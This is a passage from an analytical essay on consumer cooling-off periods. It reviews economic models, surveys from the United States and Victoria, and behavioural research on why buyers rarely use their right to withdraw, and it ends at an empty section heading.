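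A seller has a reason to offer such terms to customers who recognize his interest in making the sale, because they would value them, but customers who believe whatever he tells them would not think to ask. Michel and Stenzel report that, in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a high enough legal minimum refund benefits these credulous customers and makes the market more efficient, because it makes false claims less profitable. This works only if customers discover that the product doesn't suit them and then cancel, so Rekaiti and Van den Bergh's concern applies here too.

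### Compulsory, default or optional

Even if cooling-off periods help some buyers, the law shouldn't necessarily require them. Companies have to handle returns, they cannot be sure of a sale until the period ends, and returned goods have often lost value. Eidenmüller argues that in a competitive market all customers pay for this through higher prices, whether or not they want the right. He cites a finding that 10 percent of customers made 40 percent of withdrawals, so they withdrew about six times as often, on average, as the others.

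Another drawback of withdrawal rights, according to Eidenmüller, is that buyers learn less from their mistakes. Someone who has to live with a bad purchase may choose more carefully next time. He accepts that this lesson isn't worth much when the loss is severe or the buyer is unlikely to face a similar choice again. But he thinks a right to withdraw from every contract would remove people's incentive to think before signing.

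Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, weigh what buyers learn by having the goods against the value the goods lose meanwhile. The buyer of a jacket, for instance, learns almost everything she needs in the first hour, and further days mostly add wear. Ben-Shahar and Posner conclude that the right to withdraw has a plausible economic basis, at least as a default rule that applies unless the contract says otherwise. They also observe that American merchants often offer returns although the law, with narrow exceptions, doesn't require them to.

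Eidenmüller also explains why merchants would offer returns voluntarily. Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only an average price, which drives good sellers out. A good seller can distinguish himself by offering returns, which costs him little because few of his customers will send anything back. Eidenmüller therefore sees no compelling case for a compulsory return window in ordinary distance sales.

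He also rejects the default rule that Ben-Shahar and Posner favour, because companies write the standard terms and many would delete the right. He would instead require distance sellers to offer each customer two contracts, one with a withdrawal right and a slightly cheaper one without it. The difference in price would work like an insurance premium. One retailer already came close to this by giving customers €3 off their next order if they didn't withdraw from the last one.

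Eidenmüller wants a compulsory withdrawal period for doorstep sales because the pressure that led the buyer to sign would also affect her choice about whether to have a right to withdraw. The law restricts waivers for much the same reason. He criticizes Ben-Shahar and Posner for missing this, since their model considers only buyers who are unsure how much they will value a product.

He treats doorstep and internet sales differently because he assumes that a customer at her own computer can resist sales tactics fairly easily. He wrote in 2011 that manipulation in distance selling was rare and that other rules of contract law dealt with it well enough. These claims seem less reliable for a checkout page with a countdown timer, which can hurry a buyer without a salesman present. If the page distorts her decision to buy, it can also distort her choice between his two contracts.

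Eidenmüller also does not think that being away from a shop makes a buyer vulnerable. Like Lord Lucas in the 1964 debate, he points out that shops pressure customers too, and he thinks it is harder to break off a conversation on the seller's premises. He concluded that the law should not extend compulsory cooling-off periods to all off-premises sales. The Consumer Rights Directive, adopted the same year, extended them to most such sales.

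Timeshares, credit and life insurance fit his theory less well. Buyers' own biases, such as over-optimism or giving too much weight to the present, often distort these purchases. Eidenmüller admits that the contracts are no easier to understand at the end of a cooling-off period than at the start, so the usual reason for a delay doesn't hold. He still supports a compulsory window because the stakes are high, salesmen are often involved, and the buyer gains time to consult friends or advisers. The last reason is the most persuasive, since a second opinion can correct a mistake that the buyer wouldn't notice just by waiting.

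Inderst and Hoffmann modelled competing firms whose customers learn about a product by using it. Without regulation, these firms allow too few returns, because each ignores the effect of its terms on the others. A legal minimum return period makes the market more efficient only when firms are taking much of the gains from trade, and otherwise makes it less efficient. This supports cooling-off periods where the seller is briefly a monopolist, and counts against a single rule for all sales.

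### How a seller might reprice

A seller who has to offer a withdrawal window can also change his price. Michel and Stenzel modelled a single seller whose customers may have projection bias. Each customer is either keen on the product or not, and may feel differently in the next period. They compared an unregulated market with two policies. The first is a withdrawal right, which they call a "return policy". The second is a compulsory confirmation rule, which they call a "mandatory cooling-off period", although in ordinary legal usage that term often means a withdrawal right. Under the confirmation rule, a customer signs a letter of intent, waits, and has to confirm before the seller delivers anything.

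The parka shows how their formulas work. If each day is equally likely to be cold or mild, a parka worth $120 on a cold day and $40 on a mild one is worth $80 on average. With α at one half, customers predict an average value of $100 on a cold day and $60 on a mild one. In this example, each parka costs the seller $45 to make, returns are free, and the short delay before delivery doesn't matter to anyone.

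| | Price that earns the seller most | Who ends up with a parka | Average gain or loss per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $100 | The half who are keen when they order | −$20 |
| Withdrawal right | $120 | The quarter who are keen both when they order and when it arrives | $0 |
| Confirmation rule | $60 | Everyone | +$20 |

Without a rule, the seller does best by charging $100 and selling only to customers who order on a cold day, who on average pay $20 more than the parka is worth to them. A withdrawal right protects them from this, because they can return the parka if they don't want it when it arrives. But customers who are still keen at that point will pay $120, so the seller raises the price and captures all of the benefit. The confirmation rule works better for buyers here. Customers who confirm still don't know how they will feel when the parka arrives, so the seller cannot charge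 them more than $100. Since only a quarter of customers would be keen both when ordering and when confirming, he earns more by cutting the price to $60 and selling to everyone.

If the parka cost $30 to make instead, the withdrawal right would do much better. The seller's best price would be $80, everyone would order, and the half who kept the parka would each gain $40. Michel and Stenzel find that neither policy is always best. When returns are free, a withdrawal right never leaves buyers worse off than no rule, though it can reduce the combined gains of buyers and seller. They also find sellers don't always offer the right voluntarily when it would benefit buyers, which supports making it compulsory in some markets.

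Eidenmüller also considered a confirmation rule but rejected it. He argued that most buyers would confirm, so the extra step would mainly add cost, and that some would use the goods for two weeks and then let the contract lapse. The second objection doesn't apply to Michel and Stenzel's version, because the seller delivers only after the customer confirms. But customers then can't try the product before confirming, so the rule suits impulsive purchases better than purchases like a jacket that may not fit.

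The model assumes that a customer's chance of being keen tomorrow doesn't depend on whether she is keen today or owns the product, a premise that Rekaiti and Van den Bergh treat as a condition. The seller can therefore exploit a customer's mood but can't create a lasting one.

In Michel and Stenzel's analysis, even complete records of prices, sales and returns after lawmakers introduce a withdrawal right can fail to show whether buyers' judgment was distorted in the first place. Suppose the price rises, sales fall and some customers return the product. The seller may previously have been selling only to over-keen customers, who are now better off. Or he may have been selling to everyone, in which case customers gain nothing on average and may have had no bias at all. A researcher would need to know the total number of potential customers to tell these cases apart.

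## How often buyers use the right to withdraw

Since the late 1960s, researchers have asked sellers and buyers how often people use withdrawal rights. American studies usually found a use rate of a few percent or less, and one survey found nobody who had used the right. The rate was much higher in a survey in the Australian state of Victoria, where about one in five people who had made a purchase covered by a cooling-off law in the previous two years had cancelled one in time.

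### Connecticut's one-day window

Connecticut's cooling-off law gave buyers one day to cancel. In 1969 the *Yale Law Journal* published a study of how the law was working. Sovern describes it as the only empirical research on the subject from the decade when lawmakers wrote many of these rules. Seven dealers said at least one customer had used the right, and only two of them reported more than three cancellations since the law took effect. Legal Aid lawyers told the researchers that no client had asked them for advice before the day was over.

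Forty dealers, about 90 percent of those who answered, said they had let customers cancel even before the law, so the sample was small, at around 44. Their earlier practice also makes the low count harder to interpret, because a dealer who had always allowed cancellations might not have thought of one as a use of the new law.

The Yale researchers thought a one-day cancellation period was too short. They wrote that most buyers reconsider only after the goods arrive or the seller does the work, and dealers had good reason to delay both while the customer could still cancel. Only about half of the dealers mentioned the right aloud, so many buyers probably never learned of it. The researchers doubted that three days would change much.

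### Two surveys for the FTC

In 1981, seven years after its doorstep rule took effect, the FTC sponsored a survey in which the Public Sector Research Group questioned more than 1,400 consumers. In the previous year, 16.4 percent of them had bought something from a door-to-door seller, 31.4 percent at a product party (a sales gathering, typically in someone's home) and 12.4 percent from a salesperson at work. None of them had used the rule to cancel a purchase.

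At least 440 of these people must have bought something in one of the three ways. If 2 percent of them had cancelled, the survey would have recorded about nine cancellations, and if 0.3 percent had, one or two. It recorded none, which suggests a very low rate but doesn't show that nobody ever cancelled.

Most buyers said they knew about the right. Without prompting, 43.1 percent said they could cancel within three days. Another 40.8 percent said they knew of the right when interviewers mentioned it, though the question may have encouraged some of them to say so. Four in five said they had learned of it before agreeing to buy. But 81.8 percent did not receive their orders until the three days were over, and only seven buyers reported being unhappy before delivery.

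Buyers were mostly pleased, with 78.3 percent very satisfied and 8.3 percent not at all satisfied. Sovern counts only 28 people as less than very satisfied, a number that is hard to square with those percentages. Of the 28, 86.8 percent did nothing about it. Interviewers asked why, and people could give more than one reason:

| Reason for doing nothing | Share |
|---|---|
| "Weren't that dissatisfied" | 63% |
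| It wouldn't do any good | 27% |
| Didn't want to offend the salesperson | 27% |
| Too much trouble | 19% |

These shares describe about 24 people, so 19 percent is roughly five of them. They show that politeness towards the salesman could last after he left, but the group is too small to show how common that was.

For the survey of sellers, Walker Research interviewed 112 executives of companies involved in door-to-door sales. It asked them to estimate how many contracts customers had cancelled within three days, whether or not under the rule. The 100 who answered gave an average of 11,935 cancellations per company, or 0.3 percent of all their contracts. Those figures work out to about four million contracts for the average company, so a few very large sellers probably dominate the result.

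Cancellation rates for individual companies look different from the 0.3 percent figure for all contracts. Of the 100 executives, 47 reported at least one cancellation, and the average rate among those 47 was 6 percent. Over half of the 47 reported a rate of 1 percent, but nine reported 12 percent or more, and the highest was 28 percent. Both averages can be right. Suppose one company makes a million sales and 0.1 percent are cancelled, while another makes 1,000 sales and 20 percent are cancelled. The average of the two rates is about 10 percent, but only about 0.12 percent of all the contracts are cancelled. The 0.3 percent figure describes the typical contract and can hide small companies whose customers often cancel.

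The three-day cancellation count is probably also too low, because 35 percent of the executives either did not know whether customers had cancelled or said that distributors handled cancellations. Many companies also had their own, more generous policies. Of the 53 executives who knew their company's practice before the 1974 rule, 81 percent said the company already let customers cancel, usually for longer than three days. A customer who sent back a purchase in the second week would not appear in the count.

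### Sovern's survey of sellers

Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract*) that he had taught cooling-off laws for more than 25 years and wondered whether they had helped anybody. In 2010 three research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses that he thought the laws covered: 1,735 home improvement contractors, 100 gyms and 40 debt management firms. Of these, 175 contractors, 25 gyms and no debt management firms answered the questions, a response rate of 10.7 percent. Of the 200 businesses that answered, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, and together they had handed out at least 162,546 notices.

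Among the businesses that gave notices, 35 percent said customers never cancelled within three days, 29 percent said fewer than 1 percent cancelled, and 8 percent put the rate between 1 and 2 percent. Only five businesses reported 10 percent or more, and two of those reported at least 20 percent. Another 13 gave answers such as "very few" instead of a number. The raw answers add up to 158 businesses rather than 155, and the published percentages match the larger total, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the result.

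The low response rate is a more serious problem. Sovern thinks that people who answer a stranger's questions for no reward may be more conscientious than those who refuse, and less likely to use the sales methods the laws were meant to counter. Ten respondents volunteered that other companies used high-pressure methods, and four more said customers had complained to them about such companies. The answers also depend on the sellers' memory and honesty, and an optimistic seller may remember fewer cancellations than he had.

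The survey also missed the door-to-door salesmen for whom legislators designed the right. In 1968 the FTC's chairman estimated that the country had about two million of them. By 2012 the official count was 6,650, in a category that also included street and newspaper vendors. Many contractors visit customers at home to estimate a job, but Sovern did not ask how many closed the sale there. He counted businesses rather than contracts, so his figures can't show what share of the 162,546 notices ended in a cancellation.

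### Telling buyers aloud

When Sovern asked the sellers whether they also mentioned the right in conversation, 51 said they never did and 106 said they did at least some of the time. The two groups' customers behaved differently.

| Cancellations within three days | Written notice only | Written and spoken notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 27% |
| Some, but fewer than 1% | 27% | 30% |
| 1% or more | 20% | 43% |

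The difference was statistically significant on a chi-square test, meaning that chance alone would not easily produce it. Sovern suggests that a spoken notice reaches people who don't read contracts, and that hearing it from the seller may make backing out feel acceptable. At least sixteen states already required sellers to mention the right aloud in some sales, and the FTC's doorstep rule also requires this.

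The size of the effect is less certain. For the test, Sovern counted eleven answers like "very few" as 1 to 5 percent, and all eleven came from sellers who mentioned the right aloud. If those sellers meant less than 1 percent, the figures in the bottom row of the table would be 20 percent and about 33 percent. The top row would not change, so a substantial gap would remain.

Sellers also decided for themselves whether to mention the right, and the test does not adjust for other differences between them. A contractor with 2,000 customers is less likely than one with 20 to have had no cancellations, so if the sellers who mentioned the right had more customers, that alone would account for part of the gap. One seller said he mentioned the right when a customer was "hemming and hawing", so some of the buyers who heard about it were already having doubts. Another avoided the subject because "psychologically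 you may induce a cancellation". An experiment that assigned sellers to mention the right or stay silent would show how much mentioning it affects cancellations.

Even among sellers who told buyers about the right orally, most reported a withdrawal rate below 1 percent, and only 14 percent reported a rate of 5 percent or more. Spoken notice seems to raise use only slightly, from almost nothing.

### One in five in Victoria

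Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) contains the largest survey of buyers. Latitude Research telephoned 1,500 adults for the regulator in June and July 2008. At the time, buyers in Victoria had ten days to cancel a doorstep or telephone sale, five business days for a building contract, and three for a used car from a dealer or a home not bought at auction. The researchers chose 600 people at random and selected the rest to include enough buyers and enough people who had cancelled, then weighted the answers to represent the whole state.

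In the previous two years, 43 percent of adults had bought or cancelled something covered by these laws. Nineteen percent of adults said they had used a cooling-off right. The researchers then checked what each person had bought and when they had cancelled, which reduced the figure to 8 percent. The others may have used a warranty, a money-back guarantee or a company's own returns policy. Surveys without such checks could easily report more than twice the true figure.

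Eight of every 43 people is nearly one in five, far above the American figures. But the survey counted people over two years, whereas Walker counted contracts. Someone who signed four contracts and cancelled one counts as having used the right, so the rate per contract is probably much lower. People may also remember a contract they cancelled better than one they kept.

The kind of purchase explains some of the difference. Of the 133 people who had cancelled, 59 percent had signed a gas or electricity contract, 12 percent a landline contract and 7 percent a mobile phone contract. Most had agreed to a telephone or doorstep sale. A household that cancels a new electricity contract stays with its old supplier, which wants to help. One customer, whom the regulator calls Mandy, rang her existing provider a few days after signing with a rival. Her provider beat the rival's offer, so she cancelled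 the new contract. Of the 133, 92 percent said cancelling had cost them nothing, and 74 percent called the experience positive.

Of the buyers who cancelled, 53 percent did so because the deal was no better than what they had or was of no use to them. Another 35 percent said the seller had misled them or described the product poorly. Only 12 percent mentioned sales pressure, the reason lawmakers usually gave for the right to withdraw. Almost half cancelled within three days of signing. A three-day window might have been too short for many of the rest, but it is hard to say how many, because people often cancelled either just after signing or just before the deadline, and an earlier deadline would have prompted some of them to act sooner.

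None of the 133 had cancelled a building or retirement village contract. Builders told interviewers that a customer typically spends 12 to 15 weeks on quotes, soil tests and drawings before signing the final contract. They said 20 to 25 percent pull out during that time, so the cooling-off period begins only after these doubtful customers have left. This helps explain Sovern's results, because 175 of his 200 respondents were home improvement contractors. Many of their jobs were probably smaller than those of the Victorian house builders, but a customer who has compared quotes for a new roof also has less to reconsider than someone who has just met a salesman.

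A company's sales methods can also change its cancellation rate severalfold. At one telecommunications company, 20 percent of customers cancelled when salespeople were reassuring hesitant buyers that they could always change their minds. The rate fell to 5 percent after the company told its staff to stop. A company that sold courses on building wealth at seminars said that the one time it had promoted a refund right, about 70 percent of buyers asked for their money back. Each account describes a single company and comes from a set of 22 interviews with traders, but together they suggest that the low average covers very different kinds of sale.

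### Comparing withdrawals with shop returns

Customers return ordinary purchases more often than they cancel contracts. Sovern cites an American retail industry estimate that returns made up 8.77 percent of sales in 2012, and a consultancy's estimate of about 7 percent for online shops in 2008. Both figures are much higher than the rate most of Sovern's respondents reported and higher than the 2 to 5 percent that Eidenmüller gives for doorstep sales.

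The comparison is loose, as Sovern says. Shop returns include unwanted gifts and fraud, which the industry put at 3.4 percent of returns. A shopper can also see that a jacket doesn't fit, whereas a customer with three days to cancel often has only a contract. Clothes and kitchen gadgets are different purchases from roofs and gym memberships. The retail figure is a share of total sales, while Sovern's survey asked what percentage of customers cancelled. The figures are also old, and online shopping has changed greatly since 2008.

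The EU's withdrawal button may lead to better European figures, because sellers will hold a dated record of each use. If sellers or regulators release those records, researchers could compare them with the number of contracts.

### Contented buyers

The simplest explanation for low use is that most people were happy with what they had bought. In a 1984 article, Fred McChesney used the FTC surveys to argue that the agency's rule addressed a problem that hardly existed, and that sellers' own refund policies could deal with the rest. The consumer survey partly supports him, since most buyers were very satisfied and most of those who weren't said they didn't mind enough to act.

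In the Victorian survey, however, 24 percent of buyers had been dissatisfied or had second thoughts at some point. The share was 15 percent for used cars, 37 percent for doorstep sales and 49 percent for telephone sales. Regret was most common in the kinds of selling that cooling-off laws target. Some of these buyers cancelled, but contentment cannot explain why the others kept purchases they had doubts about.

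A satisfaction survey is also weak evidence of how well buyers chose. The American interviewers asked about purchases from the whole previous year, so a buyer might have been satisfied because she had chosen well or because she had got used to owning the item. Laboratory studies suggest that people come to prefer what they already have.

### Deterred sellers

Low use could also mean that the threat of cancellation had driven out bad selling, but the FTC heard conflicting accounts. The president of the Maryland Consumers Association said the group had received no complaints about home sales since the state's law took effect in July 1970. A Wisconsin official said a similar law had almost eliminated problems with freezer-meat plans. But an Illinois village manager said his state's law had done no good, largely because people did not know about it, and an executive of a direct-selling company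 said dishonest firms put up with the occasional cancellation.

The surveys mostly support the sceptics. Only 2 percent of the executives in Walker's survey thought the rule had increased cancellations, and 69 percent saw no effect on their own company. Four percent said it had eliminated high-pressure selling at their company, and 17 percent said it had done so in the industry. In Sovern's survey, 65 percent of those who answered said the right had cost their business nothing, and another 18 percent said very little. Costs this low probably give sellers little reason to change their methods.

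However, in the 1981 consumer survey, 76.6 percent of buyers in states with a cooling-off law for telephone sales were very satisfied, against 69.6 percent in states without one, though the researchers warned that the samples were small. Ongoing complaints about home contractors do not show whether cooling-off laws work either, because these laws are not designed to protect buyers from poor workmanship, such as a badly laid roof.

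Sellers seem to react when many customers cancel. The telecommunications company with a 20 percent cancellation rate changed its sales pitch because the cancelled sales were wasting staff time. The seminar company stopped promoting the right to withdraw when 70 percent of its buyers requested refunds. Frequent cancellations can therefore push a seller to sell more honestly or to say less about the right, depending partly on whether the law requires the seller to disclose it.

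### Unread notices

The difference between Sovern's two groups of sellers is the best evidence that written notices go unread. The Victorian figures are consistent with this. Among buyers who knew about their right when they bought, 57 percent had learned of it from the salesperson and 27 percent from the contract. Among those who went on to cancel, 71 percent had learned of it from the salesperson. Australia's parliament also received survey evidence that twice as many timeshare buyers would be likely to use their right if the notice were prominent, though the survey measured what people expected to do.

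People can also know that cooling-off periods exist without knowing their own rights. In Victoria, 85 percent of adults had heard of them, but a third of buyers did not know that one applied to their purchase when they made it. Of the used-car buyers who did know, only 34 percent could say it lasted three days. And 57 percent of adults wrongly thought the right covered property bought at auction.

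Ignorance of the right still leaves much of the low use unexplained. Most buyers in the 1981 survey said they knew of the right before buying, and none of them used it. When the Victorian researchers asked people with second thoughts why they hadn't cancelled, only 3 percent said they didn't know they could. Another 16 percent hadn't thought about it, 9 percent found it too hard, 5 percent didn't want to pay a penalty and 5 percent felt intimidated. The published chart lists the 133 people who did cancel as the respondents to this question, presumably by mistake, so the actual number of respondents is unclear.

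A mother in Victoria, whom the regulator calls Lisa, knew about her right to withdraw and had ten days to use it. She and her husband had bought a $6,000 education program after hours of sales pressure at home. They argued about cancelling until the period ran out. She was too embarrassed to admit the mistake, dreaded talking to the salesman again, and thought the small print meant she might have to pay anyway.

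### Windows that close too early

Among people in Victoria who had second thoughts but didn't cancel, the most common reason, given by 23 percent, was that the cooling-off period had already ended. The 1981 finding on delivery suggests the same problem in the United States, where the cooling-off period for doorstep sales starts on the day of the sale and four in five buyers had nothing to inspect until it was over. Sovern told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people do not realize they want to get out until the right to cancel has expired. The newspaper's example was customers of a holiday company who tried to cancel only after they had trouble booking the accommodation they wanted. The company's contracts offered no right to cancel, so the example illustrates late regret rather than a cooling-off period that ended too soon.

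More time helps little if the buyer still has nothing to look at. In 1968 an executive of West Bend, a company that sold to people in their homes, told a Senate subcommittee that customers could cancel for any reason until it shipped their order, which took four to six weeks. Fewer than 2 percent did. He was arguing against a cooling-off law and expected it to encourage more cancellations, but his customers already had far longer than three days. The EU addresses this problem more directly by starting the 14-day period when the goods arrive.

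Even buyers who receive the product within the cooling-off period may not have enough time to judge it. Another Victorian family, Louise and her husband, paid about $8,000 for an education package after a salesman told them their children were behind at school. The children later lost interest, and the family eventually got $1,000 back with the regulator's help. Louise said it would have taken more than ten days to find out whether the program was useful, and she would have felt uncomfortable returning it within the cooling-off period "because I hadn't really given it a go".

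## Why buyers who could withdraw do not

Lisa, the Victorian mother who bought a $6,000 education program, wanted to cancel and never did. Delay, forgetting and embarrassment can stop buyers like her from cancelling without changing their opinion of the product. Other buyers let the window close because they no longer want to cancel. Owning a product, or defending the decision to buy it, can make them value it more. A reminder or a simpler form might have helped Lisa, but it would do nothing for these buyers.

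### Owning the product

The economist Jack Knetsch gave each student in one class a coffee mug and had them fill in a short questionnaire. He then offered to swap the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate, and 89 percent kept the mug. Another class got the chocolate first, and 90 percent kept it. A third class chose between the two, and 56 percent took the mug. He reported these results in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989).

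If ownership had made no difference, about 44 percent of the mug owners and 56 percent of the chocolate owners would have traded, but only about one in ten did. Trading took no more than holding up a card, so the effort of trading explains little of this. The students seem to have valued an object more because it was theirs.

*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) found that students who had been given a mug typically asked about twice as much for it as other students would pay. An effect this large would undermine a withdrawal right. A buyer who paid $100 for something worth $60 to her before she owned it would keep it, because owning it would raise its value to her to about $120. The effect may be proportionally smaller for a $450 set of pans than for a mug.

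People's reluctance to give up an object also depends on how they received it and how much trading experience they have. In *Exchange Asymmetries Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Endowment Effect Theory and Prospect Theory?* (2007), Plott and Zeiler repeated Knetsch's classroom swap experiment but removed hints that the first object was a gift or the better choice, and the reluctance disappeared. List found in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) that experienced sports memorabilia dealers swapped items much more readily than ordinary collectors did. A doorstep sale is closer to Knetsch's classroom, because the salesman praises the product and the buyer has rarely bought or sold anything like it.

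Buyers can also become attached to a product before they own it. Sen and Johnson showed in *Mere-Possession Effects without Possession in Consumer Choice* (1997) that just having a coupon for a product could raise people's preference for it. A signed contract for pans that have not arrived gives the buyer a similar claim, so delaying delivery until the cooling-off period ends may weaken the buyer's attachment without preventing it.

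Australian lawmakers tried to limit how much payment and delivery discourage withdrawal. The Australian Consumer Law at first barred traders who made uninvited sales from supplying anything or seeking payment during the cooling-off period of ten business days. Since 2012 the law has let them supply goods, though not services, priced at $500 or less. CAANZ's *Australian Consumer Law Review* (2017), an official review by the country's consumer agencies, explains that the restrictions exist because buyers who have paid and accepted the goods feel more committed to the purchase and are less likely to withdraw, even if they are inclined to.

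Some traders told the review that these restrictions stopped customers from testing products. European lawmakers gave more weight to testing and started the 14-day period at delivery, so buyers inspect the goods while getting used to owning them.

### Defending the choice

Knox and Inkster, in *Postdecision Dissonance at Post Time* (1968), asked people at a Canadian racetrack to rate their horse's chances on a seven-point scale. People about to place a $2 bet gave a typical rating of 3.48. People who had committed their $2 seconds earlier gave 4.81, though their horses were no better.

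Psychologists attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A woman who thinks of herself as a careful shopper has just paid $450 for pans. She can resolve the conflict by returning them or by deciding that they are very good pans, and the second takes no effort. If she comes to believe it, she no longer wants to withdraw.

It is hard to show that choosing something makes people like it more. In many experiments, people rated several objects, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them all again. The chosen object's rating usually rose. Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise and people tend to choose the object they already liked slightly more. Enisman and colleagues (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences,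 Not Merely Reflects Them*, pooled 43 studies that avoid this problem and still found that choosing raised liking, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. That increase would lead some doubtful buyers to keep a purchase, but probably few who were sure they had made a mistake.

Paul Harrison, a marketing academic at Deakin University in Melbourne, adds that people hold on to a purchase more firmly if they have put mental, physical or social effort into the decision. He also argues in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that admitting a mistake is mentally demanding. These obstacles differ because effort can make a buyer like the product more, whereas a buyer like Lisa already knows she has made a mistake and cannot face telling the salesman.

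### When the choice stays open

A withdrawal window might protect buyers from this kind of self-persuasion while it lasts. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Gilbert and Ebert had photography students make prints and each choose one to keep. Some students knew their choice was final, while others could swap the print over the next few days. Those who could swap liked their print less. People asked to predict their feelings did not expect this, and many preferred to be able to change their minds.

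Later experiments did not repeat the photography study exactly, but they found similar effects with other choices. *Spoilt for Choice* (Hafner, White and Handley, 2012) linked the lower satisfaction to thoughts about what might have been. *Reversible Decisions* (Bullens and colleagues, 2013) found that people who could still change their minds dwelt on the drawbacks of what they had chosen and the merits of what they had rejected.

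A doorstep buyer is more likely to notice that her new pans are expensive while she can still withdraw, which is an advantage to her. She may start defending the purchase only once the cooling-off period has ended, which also helps to explain why buyers questioned months later are mostly satisfied. But noticing the drawbacks doesn't make her send the withdrawal letter, and the cooling-off period cannot prevent changes that come from using the product.

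### Delay and forgetting

Tversky and Shafir, in *Choice Under Conflict* (1992), offered students $5 to complete and return a long questionnaire. Giving the students more time made them less likely to return it. The return rate was 60 percent with a five-day deadline, 42 percent with a three-week deadline, and 25 percent with no deadline.

A longer withdrawal window helps a buyer whose enthusiasm fades slowly, but it may harm one who already has doubts on the second day, because she can put off sending the withdrawal letter until she forgets about it.

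Shu and Gneezy found that people postpone even pleasant tasks, and that a longer deadline made them more confident they would act but less likely to do so. In *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010), they gave people a pastry shop certificate valid for either three weeks or two months. Of those given three weeks, 50 percent expected to use it and 31 percent did. Of those given two months, 68 percent expected to use it and 6 percent did.

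Forgetting is a separate problem, and people underestimate it too. Ericson's *Forgetting We Forget* (2011) describes an experiment in which students chose between a smaller automatic payment and a larger one they would have to remember to claim about six months later. Their choices implied that they expected a 76 percent chance of claiming it, but only 53 percent did. A two-week window leaves much less time to forget, but a buyer who files the contract away may never think of the deadline.

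Reminding buyers that they can withdraw may not be enough to make them do it. In *Everyone Believes in Redemption* (2014), Tasoff and Letzler gave people a form they could post to collect a cash payment. About 80 percent expected to send it, and about 30 percent did. Reminders made no detectable difference, and neither did telling people how few earlier participants had sent theirs. Making the form easier to send did increase the number who sent it. If withdrawal works the same way, a shorter procedure will help buyers more than another notice.

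People tend to expect more spare time in the future than they have now, so a task looks easier the further away it is. *When Do You Want It?* (Lynch and Zauberman, 2006) applies this finding to consumer policy. A buyer signs on Tuesday believing that she will readily cancel the following week if she has doubts, but by then she is just as busy. Her mistake affects the purchase as well as the withdrawal, because she might not have signed if she had known how unlikely she was to cancel.

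Buyers also face obstacles that are not psychological. CAANZ notes that a buyer who has met only a dealer working for another company may find it hard to reach the actual supplier and get a refund. Submissions to the review described people who had no chance to reconsider within ten days because they did not realize they had made an agreement until the first bill came, possibly months later.

Poverty may make withdrawing harder. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Australian Consumer Law Review* (2016), a submission from a Melbourne legal service, cites a 2013 study in *Science* by Mani and colleagues. The study found that prompting poor people to think about money worries lowered their scores on reasoning tests by about as much as losing a night's sleep. The tests did not involve cancelling contracts, so the link to withdrawal is an inference. It is plausible because someone dealing with overdue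 bills has less attention to spare for a cancellation form.

### The Deakin experiment

These obstacles matter only because the contract continues when the buyer does nothing. *Research into potentially harmful online choice architecture*, a study of British consumers, tested preselected delivery options and protection plans and found that people had a strong tendency to keep them. It also concluded that sellers were not using defaults in a way that led people into wrong decisions, so keeping a default doesn't prove that someone has made a mistake.

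Harrison and his colleague Josh Newton tested what happens when the default changes. Harrison's Deakin University staff page lists the study as contract research between May and October 2016. Consumer Action Law Centre paid for it and was campaigning at the time for a rule that uninvited sales would lapse unless the buyer confirmed them.

The fullest account is in WEstjustice's *Knock it off* (2017), a report by Australian community legal centres on unsolicited selling. The researchers offered 759 people online a choice between $2 immediately and $1 immediately plus a chance to win $25. For the main experiment, they randomly divided the 240 who chose the gamble into four groups of 60 and gave three groups 48 hours in which their choice could change.

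| Group | What people got if they did nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The gamble | No further decision |
| Cooling-off | The gamble | Nobody switched to the $2 |
| Opt-in, participant makes contact | The $2 | Nobody confirmed the gamble |
| Opt-in, researchers email participant | The $2 | About 30 percent responded |

Published accounts disagree about the 30 percent in the last group. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) describes them as people who changed to the $2 when prompted, while WEstjustice describes them as people who actively confirmed the gamble. The second version fits the design better. The accounts also use "did not change" for the group that had to make contact, where it can only mean that people stayed silent. If WEstjustice's version is right, about 18 people in the last group replied and kept the gamble, and the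 other 42 said nothing and received the $2. A full report would settle the question, but WEstjustice still described it as forthcoming in November 2017, a year after the headline results came out.

The disagreement affects the study's best-known claim, Harrison's statement that people offered a cooling-off period don't change their minds even when they consider the alternative better. There is no published record of participants rating the two options. Consumer Action Law Centre inferred that the $2 was "subjectively better" from the 30 percent who, in its version, switched to it. That inference fails if those people instead confirmed the gamble.

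The cooling-off result is also weaker than it looks. Participants chose the gamble freely, with no salesman present, so most had little reason to regret it. None of the 60 used the cooling-off right, but with so few people the true rate could be as high as about 5 percent, so the result is consistent with most of the rates American sellers reported. The study shows that people seldom reverse a choice they have little reason to regret, but it can't show what they would do after three hours of sales pressure.

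The opt-in group, which had to make contact to keep the gamble, is more revealing. All 60 had chosen the gamble, but none sent the email, so all 60 received the $2 they had turned down. In the cooling-off group, 60 people with the same preference kept the gamble, also by doing nothing. The default determined the outcome in both groups. Harrison concluded that the cause was inertia, and the data fit that well. He also cites the ownership effect, a preference for the existing state of affairs, and a wish to be consistent as reasons why people rarely change their minds. But a wish to be consistent should have led the opt-in group to confirm the gamble.

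The amounts were tiny, as WEstjustice acknowledges. The gamble was worth more than $2 on average only if the chance of winning the $25 was above 4 percent, and the published accounts don't give the odds. Someone might reasonably decide the difference was not worth an email. Buyers of expensive goods have much more reason to act, though Lisa had $6,000 at stake and still let the deadline pass.

### How a window can help the seller

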